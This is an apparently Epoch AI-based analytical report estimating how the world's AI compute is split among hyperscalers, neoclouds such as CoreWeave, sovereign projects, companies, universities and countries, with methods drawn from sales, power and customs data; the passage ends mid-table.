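Epoch AI splits the total among the companies using two sets of analyst estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024.

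| Company | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Omdia: chips bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to 45% of revenue | Epoch AI: share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: the same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

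The two sources agree well on the split, but they aren't independent evidence for the total, because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's numbers to add up to 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. It then averaged the two sets, rounded the results, and divided them by 0.88, because data center products brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Microsoft's 19 percent of total revenue becomes roughly 21 percent of data center revenue.

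The analysts' figures end in January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so Epoch AI used capital spending to estimate purchases for 2025. Microsoft and Meta buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, so their Nvidia purchases should move roughly in line with their capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, a smaller share of its capital spending would have gone to Nvidia than before, even though AI was presumably driving the increase in that spending. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue to 13 percent.

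This check is rather loose. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got shares of about 18 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Meta, which together are five points lower than the shares it uses. If the lower figures were right for all the Nvidia chips sold so far, and no other hyperscaler had bought more than Epoch AI assumes, the five companies would own about 68 percent of the world's AI compute rather than 71 percent.

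AMD's chips matter mostly for Meta, where they provide about a fifth of the compute. Omdia estimated that Meta bought half of the units AMD sold of its main AI chip in 2024, and Microsoft bought 30 percent. Epoch AI considers these shares high because two buyers rarely take 80 percent of a product, and it uses a range of 30 to 60 percent for Meta's share in 2025.

### The correction for volume discounts

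A company with 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue gets more than 20 percent of the chips if it pays less per chip than other customers. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay around 5 to 10 percent less for servers than neoclouds do. Let $p$ be the full price, $d$ the discount and $h$ the hyperscalers' share of the market. The average price is then $p(1-hd)$, while a hyperscaler pays $p(1-d)$. Dividing one by the other shows how many more chips a hyperscaler gets for its money than the average price implies:

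$$\frac{p(1-hd)}{p(1-d)} = \frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

If hyperscalers buy half of all chips ($h = 0.5$) at a 10 percent discount ($d = 0.1$), the factor is $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.056. Suppose the full price is $40,000 per chip. A hyperscaler then pays $36,000, and the average price across all buyers is $38,000. For $3.8 billion, the hyperscaler gets about 105,600 chips, while dividing by the average price would give 100,000. A 5 percent discount lowers the factor to 1.026.

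Strictly speaking, $h$ is a share of chips, while Nvidia reports shares of revenue. If hyperscalers account for half of the revenue and get a 10 percent discount, they buy 52.6 percent of the chips, and the factor falls only to 1.053. The whole correction is also small, since 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue corresponds to 61 to 63 percent of its chips.

### How far off the total could be

Oracle's purchases are among the least certain inputs. Omdia's 2024 figure is the only analyst estimate for the company. Epoch AI bases its 2025 estimate on Oracle's capital spending, which was about $35 billion in the year to November, half as much as Meta's. That would put Oracle's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 6 percent. Epoch AI raises this to 7–8 percent because Oracle leases its data centers and says the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment.

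The Abilene campus is a check on this figure. It had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025, around half of what Epoch AI thinks Oracle had bought that year, which is plausible for Oracle's largest project. A press report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene fits the estimate less well, because that many chips should cost about $20 billion including networking.

Amazon's and Google's Nvidia purchases are hard to estimate from their capital spending, because both companies also spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon's total includes warehouses for its retail business. The best evidence is a press report from January 2025 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks. For each company, $10 billion was about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for 2025. Customers cancelled or delayed some orders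 after the racks overheated. Epoch AI mostly rules out a share of 5 percent or less for either Amazon or Google. It also considers 15 percent unlikely, because that would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

Errors in the estimates for individual companies partly cancel out in the total for all five. If Google bought fewer Nvidia chips than Epoch AI thinks, another of the five probably bought more, since Nvidia's statements limit how far off the total can be. An error in Nvidia's overall sales would also change the companies' shares less than their chip counts, because if Nvidia had sold 10 percent fewer chips than estimated, both the five companies and everyone else would own fewer.

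Larger errors could come from misreading Nvidia's statements or from chips that Epoch AI doesn't track. The next table changes one assumption at a time, using 13 million H100e as Nvidia's part of the world total.

| Assumption | Share of the five companies |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 71% |
| Google's TPUs at the low end of their interval | 70% |
| Google's TPUs at the high end | 72% |
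| Oracle owns half as much as estimated | 68–69% |
| The five own 50% of Nvidia's chips, not about 60% | 64% |
| Untracked chips are 10% of the total, and none belong to the five | 64% |
| The same, but all belong to the five | 74% |

The case with 50 percent of Nvidia's chips assumes that Nvidia always counted Meta among the "large cloud service providers." Epoch AI's reading seems better, because Nvidia used a different term when it did include Meta. A range from the mid-60s to the mid-70s seems reasonable.

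### Whether concentration is still rising

Much of the increase in the five companies' share, from 63 to 71 percent in less than two years, reflects how fast the world's stock grew. At the beginning of the period, the world had about 2.8 million H100e, a seventh of the stock at the end of 2025. The five companies must have bought about 72 percent of the compute sold in between. Their share of the stock is now close to that level, so it can rise much further only if they buy an even larger share of new compute.

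The starting figure may also be slightly too low. Epoch AI tracks TPUs only from 2023 onward, so it misses the older ones that Google still had in early 2024. If those amounted to 100,000 H100e, the group's share at the time would have been between 64 and 65 percent instead of 63 percent.

Nvidia's report for the quarter ending in January 2026 is the best evidence that concentration has peaked. Data center revenue grew 22 percent from the quarter before, and Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth. Nvidia didn't give the five companies' share for the previous quarter, but if it fell from an assumed 60 percent to 53 percent, their purchases grew by about 8 percent in three months while everyone else's grew by 43 percent. The drop could also be temporary, because large orders can shift from one quarter to the next.

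Even so, the effect on the five companies' share of all new AI compute was modest, because Google and Amazon also get many chips that Nvidia doesn't make. In the last quarter of 2025, TPUs and Trainiums made up 26.5 percent of the compute sold. If the five companies bought 53 percent of Nvidia's output by revenue and 80 percent of AMD's, they got about 67 percent of all new compute. If they had bought 60 percent of Nvidia's output, their share would have been 71 percent.

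Let $s$ be the group's share of the stock, $m$ its share of new sales and $g$ the factor by which the stock grows in a year. If no chips are retired, its share a year later is

$$s' = \frac{s + (g-1)\,m}{g}$$

If the group starts with $s = 71$ percent of the stock and gets $m = 67$ percent of new sales, and the total stock grows 2.6-fold, it would own between 68 and 69 percent at the end of 2026. If its share of new sales fell to 60 percent, it would own 64 percent, but that would require its share of Nvidia's revenue to drop to about 43 percent. If it got 75 percent of new sales, its share of the stock would rise to between 73 and 74 percent.

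AI developers that buy their own chips could push the share down further. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including other IT equipment, one gigawatt would power roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. These chips would provide 2 to 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, and Anthropic would own them instead of Google.

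More such sales may follow. SemiAnalysis names Meta, xAI, the start-up SSI and possibly OpenAI as further customers for TPUs. A sale to any of them except Meta, which is one of the five, would lower the five companies' combined share. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, describes the AI labs as "becoming hyperscalers".

Custom chips push the largest owners' share up as long as Google and Amazon keep most of them. But if the world's stock grew by about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, as the growth trend implies, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped, equal to 2 million H100e, made up about 22 percent of new compute, the same as at the end of 2025. They would help Google keep its share but not raise it much.

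Money could also become a constraint. The five companies' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) would bring it to $770 billion for the year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that this spending is growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies can still borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet, Google's parent company, did when it raised $85 billion. Spending growth of 70 percent would roughly maintain their share of Nvidia's sales, since Nvidia's data center revenue grew 75 percent in the year to January 2026.

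The evidence suggests a slight decline in the five owners' share in 2026. Their share is unlikely to fall below 60 percent by the end of the year, because that would require them to get only about 53 percent of all new compute, much less than they got in the last quarter of 2025.

### Why the chips are not all in giant campuses

The five largest owners hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, but some of it may be outside giant campuses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell computing power through cloud regions, which are groups of data centers that serve customers in a particular part of the world. They put AI chips in many of these regions because some customers want short response times or have to keep their data in a certain country. Meta also has many data centers, which run Facebook and Instagram.

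The largest campuses held only a small part of their owners' chips at the end of 2025. Amazon had about 470,000 H100e at New Carlisle and about 200,000 at its Mississippi site, together around 27 percent of its total. Microsoft had 370,000 H100e at Fairwater Atlanta in October, about 11 percent of its total. The remaining chips included some that had not yet been installed and some in other large campuses, so these percentages don't show how much was in ordinary cloud data centers.

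The five companies' AI chips could be spread across many sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026) reports that Synergy Research Group counted about 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025. The count includes other hyperscale operators and covers all kinds of computing, so many of these sites may have few AI chips or none. If the five companies had spread their 14.2 million H100e evenly over that many sites, each site would have had about 10,000 H100e and needed roughly 10 megawatts. The real distribution is far less even, but a site of that size would normally be too small for Epoch AI's list of US data centers.

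The tracked sites held an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2026. If the five companies still owned 71 percent of the world total then, between 16 and 45 percent of the total was both theirs and at a tracked site. The rest of their share, between 26 and 55 percent of the total, was somewhere that Epoch AI doesn't track.

The five companies also rent some of their sites. According to Synergy, hyperscale operators have nearly 60 percent of their capacity in facilities they built and own, and about 40 percent in buildings owned by others.

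## Neoclouds, state-backed projects, companies and universities

At the end of 2025, the five largest owners held 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else held 29 percent, or about 5.8 million H100e. SpaceX's Colossus data centers account for 0.55 million of that, Chinese companies for roughly 1 million, and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, for about 0.85 million. The remaining 3.4 million, or 17 percent of the world total, belongs to owners that Epoch AI mostly groups as "Other", and nobody has published a full list of them.

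The subtraction doesn't seem to leave out anything big. Epoch AI thinks unlisted owners hold roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, or about 3.3 million of 13 million H100e.

Sales records no longer give the right location for some of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If the true figure is around 0.7 million (the geometric mean of the range's endpoints), the unlisted owners outside China have about 2.7 million H100e rather than 3.4 million.

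### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-documented neocloud because, as a listed company, it publishes its power capacity every quarter. It has disclosed GPU counts only through the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates later counts from power capacity.

| Date | Active power (MW) | GPUs disclosed | Estimated H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 10 | 17,000 | – |
| End of 2023 | 70 | 53,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 360 | 250,000 | 249,000 |
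| End of 2025 | 850 | – | 781,000 |
| September 2026 | over 1,700 | – | about 1,750,000 |

The first step is to find how much power each GPU needs. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and the rest is IT overhead. Epoch AI's method for estimating the power of large data centers gives 1,454 watts. Almost all the GPUs CoreWeave added in 2023 and 2024 were H100s or H200s, so its fleet had about as many H100e as GPUs.

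The next step covers 2025, when CoreWeave added 490 megawatts. Epoch AI assumes that it bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the time between sale and installation fell from about three months to about five weeks during the year. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,080 watts including its share of other equipment, and the newer B300 needs 2,258. This gives about 247,000 additional GPUs, with 532,000 H100e between them. The number of GPUs roughly doubled in 2025, while the compute tripled. Dividing the compute by the power for each period gives

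$$360\text{ MW} \times 692 + 490\text{ MW} \times 1{,}086 \approx 781{,}000\text{ H100e}.$$

The last step adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on. The company planned to end 2026 with about 1.7 gigawatts, and its spending plans suggested that 145 to 200 megawatts of the increase would come in the first quarter. With a lag of five weeks, it would already have owned the chips for about 40 percent of that, or 58 to 80 megawatts. Epoch AI's total including this inventory is 852,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 811,000 to 866,000. That was 4.3 percent of the world total. (Epoch AI describes the inventory as 79,000 GPUs, but so many Blackwell chips would need about 165 megawatts. The number makes sense only if it is in H100e.)

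Epoch AI checked the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. If CoreWeave rented out its older GPUs for $2 an hour and its Blackwells for $3, and customers used 80 percent of the capacity, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The match is reassuring, but different price assumptions would have changed the result by more than the difference between the two figures. A second check used Epoch AI's estimate of 864 H100e per megawatt at Stargate Abilene in March 2026, which would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e. That check is out of date, because Epoch AI's figure for Abilene has since risen to about 1,240 per megawatt. CoreWeave can't have had that ratio at the end of 2025, since Hopper chips used about two fifths of its power.

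CoreWeave's active power has doubled since then. It reached 1.5 gigawatts at the end of June, according to the company's August release (CoreWeave, 2026), and more than 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to its next quarterly release (CoreWeave, 2026). If the 850 megawatts added in 2026 run Blackwell chips at 1,100 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the fleet has grown to between 1.7 and 1.8 million H100e. Applying the old Abilene ratio to the whole fleet would give only 1.5 million. The higher range is more likely because it counts the old and new chips separately. That range is about 4.4 percent of the roughly 40 million H100e sold by the end of September, so CoreWeave's share has hardly changed.

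Most of this power seems to be in use, since revenue grew 2.7-fold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 while average active power tripled. Some of the newest capacity may not have earned a full quarter's rent yet. On the other hand, International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the company raised prices by 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter, though many customers presumably still pay the prices in their older contracts.

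According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave had 850 megawatts spread over 43 data centers. That is an average of 20 megawatts, or about 18,000 H100e, per site, and US sites of that size are usually too small for Epoch AI's list. An inspector using a public list of large sites could therefore miss many of the sites of the world's sixth-largest owner of AI compute, but the company could provide all the addresses in a day. CoreWeave's new sites will probably be larger. It had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts in September, including more than 1.3 gigawatts outside the United States, and wants to have over 8 gigawatts running by 2030.

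A military exemption could cover part of this capacity too. CoreWeave is working with the defense contractor Leidos on cloud services for defense and intelligence agencies, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, has chosen CoreWeave for a biology project.

### The other neoclouds

CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined. Epoch AI repeats the claim without naming the third party or saying whether "larger" refers to chips, power or revenue. CoreWeave also has an interest in looking dominant. Still, Epoch AI's own impression is that no other neocloud is close to CoreWeave in size.

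If the claim holds for compute, the next 15 companies had less than 0.85 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, or under 57,000 each on average. This is hard to reconcile with another of Epoch AI's suggestions, that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute held by unlisted owners, which would be at least 1.7 million H100e. At least 0.85 million of that would have to belong to neoclouds outside the US and Europe, or to companies too small for the top 16. None of those smaller companies could be bigger than the average of the 15 above it, so covering the difference by themselves would take at least 15 more fleets of 57,000 H100e. Dozens of much smaller fleets, together with a few large Asian ones, seem more plausible. Part of the gap may also be smuggled chips that still appear in the records of Asian cloud companies.

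Nvidia invests in neoclouds and supports them in other ways so that a few hyperscalers don't dominate the market for its chips. Neoclouds as a group may therefore stay large even if individual companies fail.

For individual neoclouds, the best public evidence is often a count of chips in one cluster, an order or an announcement. Air Street Press gives these figures as of July 2026, converted here at 2.5 H100e per GB300 and 2.3 per B300:

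| Company | GPUs | Status | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park | 24,000 Hopper | Running | 24,000 |
| Mistral | 13,800 GB300 | Running | 35,000 |
| IREN | 50,000 B300 | Announced | 115,000 |
| Nscale, for Microsoft | 200,000 GB300 | Not yet running | 500,000 |

Nscale will have more than half of the compute that CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 if it delivers everything it has promised Microsoft, but none of that promised compute is running yet. Across all companies, Air Street Press tracks about 2.07 million GB200s and GB300s. Just under 5 percent of them were running in July, and about 80 percent had only been announced.

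Nebius and Lambda are among the best-known neoclouds, but Epoch AI describes their revenue as relatively small fractions of CoreWeave's. A company with a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue and similar chips would have had about 85,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This is a rough guide because revenue can include other business, and a fast-growing company may own many chips that don't yet generate revenue.

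Crusoe's compute is even harder to estimate because figures for what it owns outright are not easily available. Crusoe also builds data centers for other companies' chips, which makes it look much bigger. Treating the capacity it built at Abilene as neocloud compute would count Oracle's chips twice.

Lists of known clusters are too incomplete to fill the gap. The largest CoreWeave cluster on Air Street Press's list has 42,000 H200s, while CoreWeave owned about 249,000 Hopper chips. Even if every smaller Hopper cluster on the list belonged to CoreWeave, the list would include less than 60 percent of the company's Hoppers, and coverage of companies that publish less is probably worse.

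Finding the right company can also take several steps. ABI Research distinguishes neoclouds that build their own data centers from those that rent space in shared buildings and those that own no infrastructure. The last group rents GPUs from a hyperscaler or another provider and resells access to customers. An order would have to go to the provider that owns the chips, and a register based on how many GPUs each cloud company offers would count the same chips twice.

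### What Nvidia means by sovereign AI

Nvidia earned about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025 from what it calls sovereign AI. Epoch AI calls this a marketing term without a clear definition, but in practice it covers projects meant to give a country outside the US more AI capability or independence. Governments usually promote the projects, but companies own most of the chips, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes.

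Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue was around $200 billion, so sovereign AI's 15 percent share was about $30 billion. Nvidia shipped between 8 and 9 million H100e that year, judging by its accumulated total of 13 million and the near-tripling of its annual shipments. Fifteen percent of that is about 1.3 million H100e, or 6 to 7 percent of the world total. This estimate assumes that sovereign customers bought the usual mix of chips at the usual prices, and it leaves out earlier years, for which there is no comparable figure.

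Adding the 1.3 million to the neoclouds' compute would risk counting some GPUs twice. According to Nvidia, its sovereign revenue comes mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Several neoclouds are also based in these countries, including Nebius in the Netherlands and Nscale in the UK. Nvidia doesn't say which customers it counts, but when a European cloud company buys GPUs with its government's approval, Nvidia can classify the sale as sovereign while an analyst classifies it as a neocloud purchase. Mistral, a French AI developer with its own cluster, could reasonably be counted as a sovereign project, a neocloud or a company running its own chips.

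The combined total for sovereign AI and neoclouds other than CoreWeave depends heavily on how much the two overlap. If these neoclouds own 1.6 million H100e, the total ranges from 1.6 million, if they own all the sovereign chips, to 2.9 million, if they own none. The higher figure is more than all the unlisted owners outside China appear to have, so at least some overlap is almost certain. Sovereign AI could also overlap with hyperscalers' data centers outside the US, but Nvidia's description of its customers suggests that this overlap is small.

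The best-known national projects are mostly not running yet. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, plans up to 600,000 GB300s, or 1.5 million H100e, and South Korea's national program would have 260,000 Blackwell chips. Neither country is among the five that Nvidia named. In July, Air Street Press found only 20,024 GPUs running in standalone Blackwell systems. Deutsche Telekom has half of them in Munich, and the others belong to SoftBank in Japan, Naver and SK Telecom in South Korea, and E2E Networks in India.

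If all of these and Mistral's cluster count as sovereign AI, they total about 80,000 H100e, or 6 percent of what Nvidia seems to have sold under that label in 2025. The rest must be in clusters the index misses, or had not yet been installed.

Company ownership makes it easier to order sovereign projects to shut down than state ownership would, because the order can be addressed to a company. But the government that would have to issue the order may have promoted the project so that the country wouldn't depend on others' decisions about AI, and it might well ask for an exemption.

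### Companies that run their own chips

Some companies buy AI servers instead of renting them, for instance to keep confidential data in their own buildings. Their fleets are the least documented in this part of the market. Tesla is an exception, having told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for AI training at the end of September 2025, which was less than 1 percent of the world total.

Tesla didn't explain how it converts its chips into H100-equivalents, and Tesla's figure covers training, not the computers in its cars. Air Street Press lists Tesla's Cortex cluster at about 66,000 H100-equivalents, so the company may have a second large group of chips that isn't on that list, or the two sources may convert the hardware differently.

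The total for all such companies has to be estimated by subtraction. Unlisted owners outside China have about 2.7 million H100e. Universities and public laboratories have perhaps 0.25 million of that, which leaves 2.45 million for companies and the smaller neoclouds. If neoclouds own 1.7 million, as Epoch AI's suggestion implies, companies have about 0.75 million. If instead CoreWeave's claim is right and all neoclouds outside the top 16 own only half as much as the 15 below CoreWeave, neoclouds have at most 1.3 million and companies have about 1.2 million.

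A reasonable middle estimate is 0.85 million H100e, although the true number could easily be half or twice that. Seven fleets the size of Tesla's would add up to this total, as would 850 companies with 1,000 H100e each. A company could reach 1,000 H100e with 125 ordinary eight-GPU servers, which need about 1.5 megawatts. The servers would fit in one room of a corporate data center, and nothing visible from outside the building would reveal them.

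IDC's server tracker, which separates cloud from on-premises spending, offers another way to test the estimate that companies own 0.75 to 1.2 million H100e. That range would be 6 to 9 percent of Nvidia's compute, since each percentage point is 130,000 H100e, slightly more than Tesla's fleet. Companies' share of spending should be higher, because smaller buyers pay more per chip and often choose cards with less computing power for the money. On-premises spending would also include universities and public laboratories, so using it without correcting for both factors would overstate the compute that companies own.

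### Universities and public laboratories

Public supercomputers are much easier to count. Their operators publish exact hardware lists, partly because taxpayers fund the machines and researchers have to apply for time on them. These four are among the largest or best known:

| System | Country | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,100 |
| JUPITER | Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 23,500 |
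| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | 10,800 |
| Isambard-AI | UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 |
| All four | | | 84,000 |

A GH200 contains one Hopper GPU and counts as one H100e. The MI300A, which AMD designed mainly for scientific computing, has about 99 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed. Together the four systems have less AI compute than Tesla and about 6 percent as much as Colossus 2. H100e understates their capacity for scientific work, because simulations of weather or materials need more precise arithmetic than AI does.

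Adding the less prominent machines requires some guesses. If there are another 100 national and regional centers with 1,000 H100e each, and 500 universities with 100 each, the total would be about 230,000 H100e, just over 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Doubling the number of universities would add only 50,000. For a global cut in compute, the whole group matters less than a single large commercial campus, although hundreds of researchers may share one university cluster.

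New government machines could change this quickly. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is getting two systems, Solstice and Equinox, with a total of 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 275,000 H100e. These two alone would more than double the group's compute, though the world's total AI compute is growing at a similar pace.

Large public systems can fall below a reporting threshold. El Capitan has 44,100 H100e, fewer than the 50,500 at which the reporting rule in President Biden's order would have applied. The machine is easy to find, but the government might be tempted to exempt it because its main job is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States doesn't have to test them. At universities, the central computing office often knows about the main cluster but may not know about servers that individual research groups have bought.

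### The groups compared

The following estimates refer to the end of 2025. The ranges are judgments about how far the assumptions could be off, not statistical intervals.

| Group | Share of world AI compute | Number of holders | Typical site | Ease of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 4% | One company, 43 data centers | 20 MW, 18,000 H100e | Easy with the company's records, otherwise uneven |
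| Other neoclouds | 8% (5–11%) | Dozens, perhaps over 100 | Hundreds to tens of thousands of H100e, often in rented halls | Moderate for large firms, hard for small ones |
| Companies with their own chips | 4% (2–7%) | Hundreds or thousands | A few servers to 66,000 H100e | Hard without sales records |
| Universities and public laboratories | 1% (0.5–2%) | Hundreds | Mostly under 1,000 H100e, the largest about 44,000 | Easy for national systems, moderate for the rest |
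| Chips smuggled into China | 3–4% (1.5–8%) | Unknown | Unknown | Very hard |
| *Sovereign AI (overlaps with the groups above)* | *6–7%* | *Dozens* | *Thousands of H100e, with far larger sites planned* | *Easy for announced projects* |

The sum excludes sovereign AI because most of its chips already appear in the other rows. Those five rows add up to about 21 percent, and SpaceX and the official chip stock of Chinese companies make up the rest of the 29 percent outside the five hyperscalers.

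Chips can also be counted twice when data describe capacity instead of ownership. For example, Meta has a cloud contract with CoreWeave, and Nvidia rents back some of the chips it has sold. Nvidia's researchers use neocloud capacity, and its cloud division reportedly runs on chips at Oracle and neoclouds.

CoreWeave's row is the most reliable, because its own filings support the estimate and it can be partly checked against revenue. The sovereign share depends on Nvidia's unpublished classification of its customers, and the Tesla figure depends on one investor presentation. Almost everything else depends on Epoch AI's estimates of total sales and of what the hyperscalers bought. An error in those estimates changes the small owners' totals by a much larger percentage than the large owners'. If the hyperscalers own 50 percent of Nvidia's compute instead of 60 percent, their total falls by 1.3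 million H100e, or about 9 percent. The unlisted owners' compute rises by the same amount, from 3.4 to 4.7 million, or almost 40 percent.

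## Which countries the chips are in

About 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures come from the AI Chip Imports explorer, which Epoch AI released in October 2026. They count chips by location, regardless of who owns or rents them, and China's share includes the chips it makes itself. The remaining 18 percent, approximately, is spread over many countries.

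The US share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's results, gives the US share of new compute by period. The table's volumes come from Epoch AI's chip sales estimates.

| Period | New compute (million H100e) | US share |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | 7 | 60–63% a year |
| 2025 | 13 | about 72% |
| January–June 2026 | 11 | 78% |

Weighting the yearly shares by volume gives 71 to 72 percent for the whole period, which is consistent with the total. By the same calculation, the US had about 68 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. If the US keeps getting 78 percent of new compute and the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, its share of the stock will be about 76 percent in mid-2027.

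China received 18 percent of the chips but slightly less than 10 percent of the compute, so the average chip that went there is about half as fast as the average chip that went elsewhere.

### How trade records become national shares

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, notes in a report on Epoch AI's method. (Packaging means mounting the finished silicon, usually together with its memory, so that it can go on a circuit board.) Almost every chip then has to cross a border to reach a data center, and customs officials record the shipment. Chips that China makes for itself may never cross one, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production. In its simplest form, the calculation for a country $k$ is

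$$C_k = M_k - X_k + D_k$$

where $M_k$ is the AI hardware it imports, $X_k$ is what it exports and $D_k$ is what it produces. Dividing $C_k$ by the sum for all countries gives the national share.

Leaving out exports would badly distort the result, because many chips pass through a third country where a company builds them into servers. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh) finds that Mexico, the main example, is a key market for both US imports and US exports of AI-related goods. S&P Global (2026) reports that 93.9 percent of Mexico's server exports went to the US in a recent 12-month period. If Mexico imported $10 billion worth of chips and exported all of them inside servers, about $9.4 billion worth would end up in the US, $0.6 billion elsewhere and none in Mexico. Adding up gross imports would count the same chips twice and give Mexico the largest share.

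Raw trade statistics for chips of all kinds are even more misleading. According to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, Hong Kong was the largest importer of processors in 2023, mostly because traders re-export the chips from there. Vietnam imports more chips than the US, as the think tank AEI points out, but most of them leave again in phones and other devices or as packaged chips.

Finding the AI hardware in these records is difficult too. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that US imports under the customs code for GPUs were far smaller than Nvidia's production would suggest, probably because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards. The codes for complete computers also cover machines that have nothing to do with AI. Taiwan's public export data, for instance, put cheap notebooks and Nvidia's AI servers under one heading, according to Tom's Hardware. Two countries may also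 classify the same shipment differently, which makes it harder to match one country's exports with another's imports.

Customs records give values in dollars, so the last step is to convert dollars into compute, and the result depends heavily on the chip. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these at only about 220,000 H100e. At $37,200 per GPU, the same money would have bought GB200s totaling 1.2 million H100e.

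Customs records have an advantage over company accounts because they track where goods are shipped. Global companies often centralise billing in one hub and have products shipped elsewhere, according to a Singaporean official cited by Fortune (2025), so Nvidia's sales by billing address made Singapore look like a huge buyer.

### What misdeclared goods do to the result

Customs data depend on accurate declarations, which smugglers have reason to falsify. In June 2026, Malaysian officers found AI chips worth about $13 million in 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that the paperwork described them as ordinary computer components. If the shipment had left, customs records would not have listed it as a server export, and the chips could still have been counted in Malaysia's total.

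Comparing both countries' records can reveal some of this trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, and they cost as much per H100e as those in the largest US chip-smuggling indictment ($2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100e), it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, or 0.9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Whether an estimate places this compute in Malaysia or China depends on whether it uses Malaysia's export records or China's import records.

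The comparison fails when the declarations on both sides are false, or when the chips go through several countries. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. It had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 (111,000 H100e) as possibly diverted, though nobody has proved where they are.

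These cases are large relative to Malaysia's compute but small relative to the world's. Moving 200,000 H100e from one country to another would change China's share at the end of 2025 by one percentage point and leave the US share unchanged. Undetected smuggling is a bigger source of uncertainty.

### The countries behind the other 18 percent

If the national shares still held in November 2026, when the world had about 37 million H100e, countries other than the US and China had around 6.7 million. Malaysia is a strong candidate for third place. Its largest known AI data centers, DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas sites and Bridge Data Centres' MY06, are in Johor, the state across the water from Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about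 0.7 million H100e between January and October. The three Johor sites hold about 94 percent of the compute at such sites, which implies that they have at least 660,000 H100e, or 1.8 percent of the world total.

The next table compares them with sites running in other countries. Its figures are minimums because every country listed also has AI chips outside these sites.

| Country | Large documented sites or systems | Thousand H100e |
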